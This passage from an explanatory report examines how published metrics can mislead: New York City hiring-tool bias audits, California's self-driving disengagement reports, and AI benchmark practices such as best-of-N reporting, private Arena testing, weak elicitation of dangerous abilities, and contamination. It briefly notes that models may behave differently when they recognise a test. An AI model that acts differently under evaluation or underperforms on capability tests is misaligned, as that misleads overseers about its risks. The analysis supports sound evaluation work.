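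An employer that withholds a bad audit may simply be following legal advice. The law offers no protection from lawsuits based on a published audit, and an employer could pay at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues say that a discrimination case can cost much more, although the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first settlement in an algorithmic hiring case cost the employer only $365,000. How likely each outcome is probably matters more. Suppose an employer that withholds its audit has a 1% chance of paying a full year of fines, an expected cost of $5,475. Withholding is then cheaper if publication would raise the chance of a $365,000 settlement by more than 1.5 percentage points.

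### What goes into a published ratio

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

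The most widespread problem was missing demographic data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those who had. The law requires the audit to state how many people it left out for this reason, but the impact ratio covers only the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move. Let $n$ be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, $s$ the number of these whom the tool advanced, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between the rate if the tool had rejected them all and the rate if it had advanced them all:

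$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the employer publishes a ratio of 0.9 for women. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 0.375, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 65/120 and the ratio would be 1.08. These 20 people are only 9% of the 220 applicants, but without their data the published figure cannot rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule.

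On this calculation, 70% of the ratios with the necessary data could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82, just above the threshold. The 28% is still a worst case, because it assumes the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group.

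Employers may not have lost the data deliberately. Applicants can decline to answer questions about race and sex, and some do because they fear discrimination. But an employer whose published ratio is already 0.9 has little to gain from finding out more about the applicants left out of the calculation.

The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's version advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6, while nine other employers each advance 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The pooled rates are 500 out of 1,000 men and 480 out of 1,000 women, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.96. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to contribute some data of its own, but readers usually cannot tell how much each one contributed. Employers often set their own cut-off scores, so a tool that is fair at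 one company may be unfair at another.

Gerchick and colleagues found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers is legal and could explain this. But a job applicant comparing these companies would have thought there were four sets of evidence when there may have been only one.

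If an employer has too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as about 16% of the reports did. Some audits used randomly generated scores for fake applicants, and others used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores favour no group on average, whatever the tool does to real applicants, so such an audit would be very unlikely to reveal a biased tool. But the rules require the summary to explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from, which is how outsiders spotted the problem.

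Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but in the audits that Wright and colleagues studied, it removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. An employer that attracts few Native American applicants may therefore never have to report how its software treats them.

These problems arise mostly from what the rules allow, and an honest employer could run into all of them. Auditors have raised similar concerns. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements, impact ratios and data reliability among the difficulties they met in building software to automate the audits.

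Employers and vendors have more control over how they describe the results, and some of their descriptions were misleading. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed.

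### How well the city checked

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. An applicant who does not know that an employer used a tool is unlikely to complain about it. Even people who tried to complain might not have reached the department. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the New York State Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline never got through to the right agency.

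The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years. The department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department failed to check public documents against a fairly simple list of requirements, which should be the easiest part of enforcing a rule with a fixed measure. It would be much harder to find out whether an employer had wrongly decided that the law did not apply, or had filed away a bad audit. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. DLA Piper, which advises employers, suggests they consider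 having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally protects such advice from disclosure in court.

The law still made some useful information public. Federal regulators ordinarily see a company's selection rates only if they pursue a complaint. Now there are public figures for tools from 22 vendors, and about half of the audits contain a ratio low enough to merit a closer look. The reports also show how often employers lack the data to say whether their tools are fair. Job applicants, whom the law was supposed to help, have benefited less. The students typically clicked through more than 15 web pages without finding what they were looking for, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

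### California's disengagement reports

California's measure for self-driving cars counted disengagements on the road. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced reporting in 2014, when it first allowed companies to test such cars with a driver aboard. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For driverless cars, it covered switching off the technology when the safety of the passengers, the public or the car required it.

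Each company reported once a year, for the 12 months to 30 November. For each disengagement, it had to state what kind of road the car was on, whether a driver was aboard, who or what had initiated the disengagement, and what had caused it, in language a non-technical reader could follow. It also had to report how many autonomous miles each car had driven each month. Anyone could divide the total miles by the number of disengagements, though the rule did not require that figure, and a higher result looked safer.

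The reports covered only part of the testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They could also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer a commercial service. Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That averages about 22 million miles a year, while all companies together reported about 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, so the reports presumably missed much of Waymo's driving.

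AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended the duty by requiring companies to report disengagements by deployed cars from July 2025, but it did not become law.

### How to change the figure without changing the car

Miles per disengagement depends on how well a company's cars drive, but also on where it tests them and what it counts as a disengagement. Suppose a hypothetical company's cars disengage once every 500 miles in a crowded city centre, once every 1,000 miles on ordinary streets and once every 20,000 miles on freeways. In one year, they drive 20,000 miles in the city centre, 60,000 on ordinary streets and 20,000 on freeways. That produces $40+60+1=101$ disengagements, or about 990 miles per disengagement.

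The company could raise this figure in three ways:

| | Reported miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original testing | 100,000 | 101 | 990 |
| Moves 40,000 miles from ordinary streets to freeways | 100,000 | 63 | 1,587 |
| Does its city-centre testing in another state | 80,000 | 61 | 1,311 |
| Decides that 40 of the takeovers were merely cautious | 100,000 | 61 | 1,639 |
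| All three | 80,000 | 14 | 5,714 |

In the last row, the company first changes its routes, which leaves 23 disengagements in California, and then decides that nine of these were merely cautious. It can report a figure nearly six times as good as the original without changing its cars or software.

The measure could also hide progress. If the company halved its disengagement rate everywhere and then tested only in crowded city centres, it would report 1,000 miles per disengagement, almost the same as before. It would learn the most about its remaining faults from city-centre tests, but each fault it found would worsen its reported figure. Test drivers could also worsen the figure by taking over at the first sign of trouble, so a company that cared about its ranking would have had a reason to tell them to wait a little longer.

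### Was the measure gamed or just poor?

The example shows what the rule made possible, but it is not evidence that companies chose their routes for this purpose. A company may test on freeways because it intends to run a freeway service, or in Arizona because the permits are simpler. A company could also reach a lenient count by reading the rule honestly, since people can disagree about whether safety required a takeover.

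Even the DMV did not describe the rule consistently. The regulation required companies to report failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why it dropped the measure, the DMV says that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed this description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the regulation's text. Even if both acted in good faith, their figures would have been little help in judging whose cars were safer.

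The count also gave every event the same weight. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The cause was a set of tiny rounding errors that the car had wrongly treated as an error in its location. This would presumably count as one disengagement, as would a driver calmly taking over well before a difficult junction.

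The most serious allegation that a company misled the DMV concerned a crash video rather than disengagements. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path. The California State Assembly says that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. If the claims are true, this was a direct form of selective reporting, and a better definition of a disengagement would not have prevented it.

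Companies had long been unhappy with the measure. In comments on the DMV's 2025 proposals, they opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that it was no longer a meaningful indicator of safety. They preferred to compare their collision rates with those of human drivers. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records these objections and accepts the recommendation to remove the reports. Although the companies had an obvious interest in reporting less, their criticism could still be right.

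However, a company that has driven only 50,000 test miles may have had no serious collisions, so the DMV would learn very little from its collision rate. Disengagements are more frequent, so the DMV could use them to see that a new company was having trouble before anybody got hurt. They were probably most useful for following one company on similar routes over several years, and least useful for ranking companies.

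The reports also made public which companies were testing in California, how many miles each car drove every month and what the company thought had gone wrong. Companies would otherwise have had no duty to disclose this. The DMV said that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" and were meant to give insight into each company's operations, which they did reasonably well for cars in testing. The DMV knew much less about cars in commercial service. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV learned about cars stranded in traffic only from the news and social media.

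### The rules that replaced disengagements

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. They replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures:

| What companies report | What counts | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | The test driver takes over after a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Yes | Yes |
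| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Yes | No |
| Crashes | Any crash in California that federal rules require companies to report | Yes | Yes |
| Distance | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes |

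The biggest improvement is that most of these duties also cover deployed cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must now report how long a driverless car was stuck if it had to wait for someone to retrieve or drive it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others from the same fleet stopped at the same time. This duty does not cover a car that stops for a few minutes and then continues by itself, so many of the stops during the power cut might have gone unreported even under this rule.

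The new reports should also make a company's choice of route easier to see. When a system fails during testing, the company must report the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates the car to within about 11 metres. The DMV can also ask for more information about the incident. It could therefore notice if a company's failures all happened on freeways because the company hardly drove anywhere else.

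Minimum test distances limit route choice more directly. A company that wants to test ordinary cars without a driver must first complete 50,000 miles with a driver, throughout the area and conditions in which it plans to operate. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says that these miles must all be in California because places such as San Francisco are so complex. Developers of heavy trucks need 500,000 miles but may drive up to 400,000 of them in other states, if the conditions are comparable and they provide a summary of the testing there. The DMV must also approve the company's "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country.

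Companies still have some control over the figures. The new definition of a system failure requires a malfunction, although it includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". If a test driver takes over because the software has misjudged a cyclist's speed, a company could argue that the software made a poor decision but did not malfunction. The old rule would have counted that takeover if safety required it. The DMV wanted to exclude routine interventions, but the new definition may also exclude some of the most important mistakes.

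The braking rule is much more precise. The DMV had good reason to collect these data, because cars that brake suddenly are liable to be hit from behind. *Analysis of pre-crash scenarios and contributing factors for autonomous vehicle crashes at intersections*, which the California State Assembly cites, found that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But the rule excludes sharp stops on streets with a 25 mph limit. It also excludes stops at 4.9 m/s², so a company could avoid these reports by programming its cars to brake slightly more gently. Gentler braking might prevent some rear-end collisions, or it might leave a car unable to stop in time for a pedestrian.

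From July 2026, police officers can issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech. These notices give the DMV evidence that does not depend on the company's own sensors or on how the company classifies the event. However, the manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. Officers do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly says it is unclear how the police could check that the DMV had received the notice.

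## Reporting the best of several results and training for the test

A developer can run a well-designed test, score it correctly and still publish a figure of little use to readers. If it ran the test several times and reported only the most convenient result, the figure depends partly on luck and on the number of runs. If it trained the model on the test's questions or similar ones, the figure may reflect that training more than the ability readers care about.

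### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer has $N$ versions of a model that are all equally good at refusing dangerous requests. It tests each version once, and each score is the true value $\mu$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\dots,X_N)]=\mu+c_N\,\sigma$$

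where $c_N$ depends only on the number of versions. For ten versions it is about 1.54. With an error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average, and the developer could present this as progress over an earlier model that it had tested only once.

| Versions tested | $c_N$ | Expected overstatement if $\sigma$ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
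| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

An error of 2 points is realistic for a medium-sized benchmark. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/500}$, or 1.9 points. But versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the overstatement by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 1.5 points for ten versions.

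Trying several prompts on one model has the same effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for 11 models, then compared ways of reporting the results on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions they had used to pick it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Luck does not explain the whole gap, because the reference averaged over several good prompts instead of taking one. In the worst case, the best prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether the search had beaten the default prompt in only 15 of 44 comparisons. A developer can avoid this problem by picking the prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, but the final score then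 has a larger random error.

Leaderboards favour lucky models even if every developer submits only one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 entries at the time. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the two joint leaders' score of 79.2%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated boost from luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

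### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that developers could test several unreleased versions anonymously, see the results in private and release only the best one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard, and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

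To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two copies of a model without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

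Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. In its own analysis, testing 50 versions raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation's result depended entirely on how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions would vary. It also distinguished picking a lucky version from picking a better one, which it described as part of a benchmark's job.

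Arena was right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies could be chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. But if that margin is a 95% interval, $\sigma$ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high by luck. Arena's estimate implies a $\sigma$ of about 5, presumably because it assumed more votes for each version.

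Arena distinguishes luck from quality, and both can contribute to the winner's lead. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winner's score should exceed the average by $c_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and luck accounts for $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that lead. With ten versions and both standard deviations at 10 points, the winner would lead by about 22 points, of which about 11 would reflect better quality.

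*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena can remove the part of a score that is due to luck by collecting new votes after a model's release. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, began to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Developers may still test several versions, and the site shares the private results only with them.

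New votes do not help if a developer picked or trained a version to suit Arena's voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Arena's statement that the Llama 4 model Meta had listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable model. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to Singh and colleagues did not address cherry-picking, which he thought hid useful information about how well the companies were doing.

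Developers can also release near-identical models publicly and let each one collect its own votes. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 2026, and some models rose seven or more places when their developer added one identical copy. Small errors can move a model many places because the scores are so close. The top model won only 58% of its contests against the one in 20th place.

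A developer has more freedom in its own safety report than on Arena, because it runs the tests itself and usually nobody collects new results before the public reads the report.

### Low scores on dangerous abilities

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the convenient result is a low score, and a developer can get one by not trying very hard. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is

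$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx0.40$$

A report can truthfully give either 5% or 40%. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

The developer could also make ten attempts and see no successes, which would happen 60% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

An average over many tasks is harder to interpret. A model that averages 5% might have a 5% chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts would solve about 40% of them. Or it might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts would add nothing. On *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 27% to 72% with ten attempts, whereas an equal chance of solving every task would have given about 96%. Readers can tell which situation applies only if the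 developer reports results for each task.

Tests of refusals have the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that all its models looked fairly safe with few samples per prompt, scoring between about 0.77 and 0.99. But running the same prompts repeatedly produced some unsafe answers. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 tries.

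Weak elicitation lowers scores in much the same way. Testers normally limit how many tokens, or small chunks of text, a model can read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with token budgets typically ten to 1,000 times the usual limit. They also let the models summarise earlier work to save space and submit answers more than once. The larger budgets substantially improved scores on tests of hacking, mathematics and expert knowledge. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a developer that keeps the same limit from one release to the next may understate its models' abilities by more each time.

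In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, a developer that uses a tenth of the budget will report a score about 13 points lower. A small budget lowers scores most on long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A limit of 10 million tokens would therefore exclude many of the projects that a regulator has most reason to worry about.

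A low score can still be accurate. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. A hacker can often find out immediately whether an attempt worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may have to wait days or weeks.

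Question format can matter as much as the effort. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that asking the same questions as multiple choice instead of open-ended changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. A developer that tried both formats could publish the better result. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The Evaluation Differential*.

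### Contamination and practice

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in the training data. It is often accidental, because developers train on large parts of the public internet. Practice means training on tasks similar to those in the test. This can be legitimate, as when a developer trains a model on software problems because it wants the model to write better software. Practice makes a score misleading when the score improves more than the ability does.

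Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for the test's text. Some benchmark designers make this easier by adding a canary string, a distinctive marker that developers can use to filter out the benchmark's files. Outsiders cannot search the data, but they can ask the model to complete a question or recite the reference answer. Success is good evidence of contamination, but failure is weaker evidence against it, because a model can learn from a question without memorising it.

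Practising for a test leaves no copied text to find, so the best sign of it is a score that rises on that test and not on others. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with data from Arena making up none, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each copy with the same rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. As the share of Arena data grew, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it.

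Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment did not measure the gain on the real leaderboard. The trained copies may also have become better at the kinds of question Arena's users ask, an improvement MMLU might not detect. Readers would need a different test of those skills to find out whether they had.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experienced engineers had helped remove faulty problems from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of contamination. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for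 some tasks.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, such as tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so an uncontaminated model might struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A further rise so close to that ceiling could be a sign of contamination.

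The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals look better. This is possible, but OpenAI's own model was among those that reproduced the answers from memory.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The best models' scores on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete answers could pass, while others required details that the instructions left out.

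If a law had named SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers would now have to report a score that the benchmark's publisher no longer trusts. Keeping the questions private would reduce contamination, but in a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), it widened the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on a few benchmarks.

### What a reader could detect

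Readers cannot detect most of these practices from the published figure. A score of 78% looks the same whether it came from the only run or the best of ten.

| Practice | What outsiders could notice | What the developer would need to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best version, prompt or run | A lower score when they repeat the test on the released model | How many it scored, with all the results |
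| Making too few attempts at dangerous tasks | More successes when they make more attempts | Attempts and successes for each task |
| Setting a small budget | A score that is still rising at the limit, if the report shows a curve | Scores at several budgets, with the tools and feedback the model had |
| Choosing a favourable question format | The format, if the report names it | Results in every format it tried |
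| Training on the test's questions | A model that can recite them | How it searched the training data and what it found |
| Practising on similar tasks | A rise on one benchmark but not on related ones | What it practised on, and scores on tests it did not prepare for |

A developer could state in one sentence that it had scored ten versions, and a reader who knew the random error could then estimate how much luck had raised the reported score. The developer could describe its budget and number of attempts almost as briefly. California's SB 53 does not require any of this in the public summary.

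Readers would still have to trust the developer's count, because unreleased versions leave no public record. Low scores for dangerous abilities are especially hard to check, since outsiders can usually test only the public model, with its safeguards on.

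## What frontier developers report

Researchers have examined several hundred reports by AI developers. Most date from before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they mainly show what companies published when hardly any law required it. They provide a baseline for judging how reporting requirements change what companies publish, and they already contain many of the gaps that critics of the new laws worry about.

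### Detail about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which were entirely by outsiders. They scored how much detail each report or source gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

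A report scored 0 on a topic it left out and 1 if it included only a vague remark, such as a statement that the model can be biased. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, such as a bare benchmark score. To score 3, it had to give enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation and put the result in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' reports averaged 2.64. The study's quarterly figures for reports that accompany a new model average only 0.56, so the 0.77 must include reports that developers published later.

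The comparison favours outsiders, however. Reuel and colleagues found most outside studies by searching for each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed papers from those searches. An outside study of bias was almost certain to cover it in detail, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model and got a zero for each topic it omitted. This probably explains only part of the gap. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between providers and countries, an outside source had 9 to 106 times the odds of a higher score, depending on the topic.

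Reporting also became less detailed over time. The table combines the study's quarterly averages into years, weighted by the number of models:

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

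Some of this decline may reflect a change in which developers were releasing models, and the study included only 17 models from 2022. But individual companies also reported less. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The fall in environmental reporting is clearer, because bias reporting recovered to 1.09 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025.

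The scores measure how much a developer explained about an evaluation, not the evaluation's quality, so a thorough account of a badly designed bias test could get a 3. The study therefore cannot show how often developers choose convenient evaluations over informative ones. But when a developer reports only a vague remark or a bare test score, readers have little chance of telling which kind it chose.

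### What developers say about their motives

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One, at a for-profit company, said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

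Fear of looking bad can also encourage testing. Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic, and interviewees attributed this partly to companies' worries about their reputations. A user who gets a hateful answer can post it online whether or not the company tested for it, so the company gains by finding the problem first. Outsiders cannot work out the emissions from a training run without the company's data, so staying silent about emissions is much safer. This fits the economic argument that developers have more reason to test for hazards that others could discover.

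Several interviewees described practical obstacles instead. They said that good evaluations did not exist for most of the topics, that designing new ones took a lot of time, and that organisations lacked the staff. One complained that some companies that rent out computing power will not even reveal the postcode of their data centre, which developers need to estimate emissions. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are, and developers outside Europe and North America seldom agreed to take part.

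Holden Karnofsky helped design the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' dangerous abilities. He later said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. Karnofsky added that he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His remark is still good evidence of the incentive, because he had little to gain by admitting to it. The pressure came from the consequences a bad result would have had for the company, and it arose under a voluntary policy, with no regulator involved.

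### The benchmarks companies advertise

Release announcements probably reach many more readers than system cards do. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Only a few were widely used, among them GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

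Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find few results in common. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in these announcements less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress.

The figures also have more innocent explanations. The study covered models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and GPQA Diamond is not a suitable test for a speech model. A benchmark released in November 2025 could appear in only a few of the releases studied. Of the 146 benchmarks used by only one developer, 57 appeared in more than one of that developer's releases, so those developers were at least applying the same test to successive models.

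Companies also increasingly write the tests. Among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 52.3% of authors worked in industry, and the figure was 64.5% for benchmarks published in 2025. These authors did not necessarily work for the company that advertised the result. But a company that designs a benchmark knows what its models are good at, and a competitor may not want to promote that benchmark.

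Baack and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, where developers publish most of their safety results. Their findings, including the 63.2% figure, therefore cover how companies advertise what a model can do, not how they report danger.

Safety results are often missing for AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading agents, based on information available up to the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. Many agents run on a model that has one, but its tests may not cover what happens once the agent has a browser and a user's passwords. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, said that developers were much more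 forthcoming about what their agents could do than about safety, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing".

### Chemical and biological tests

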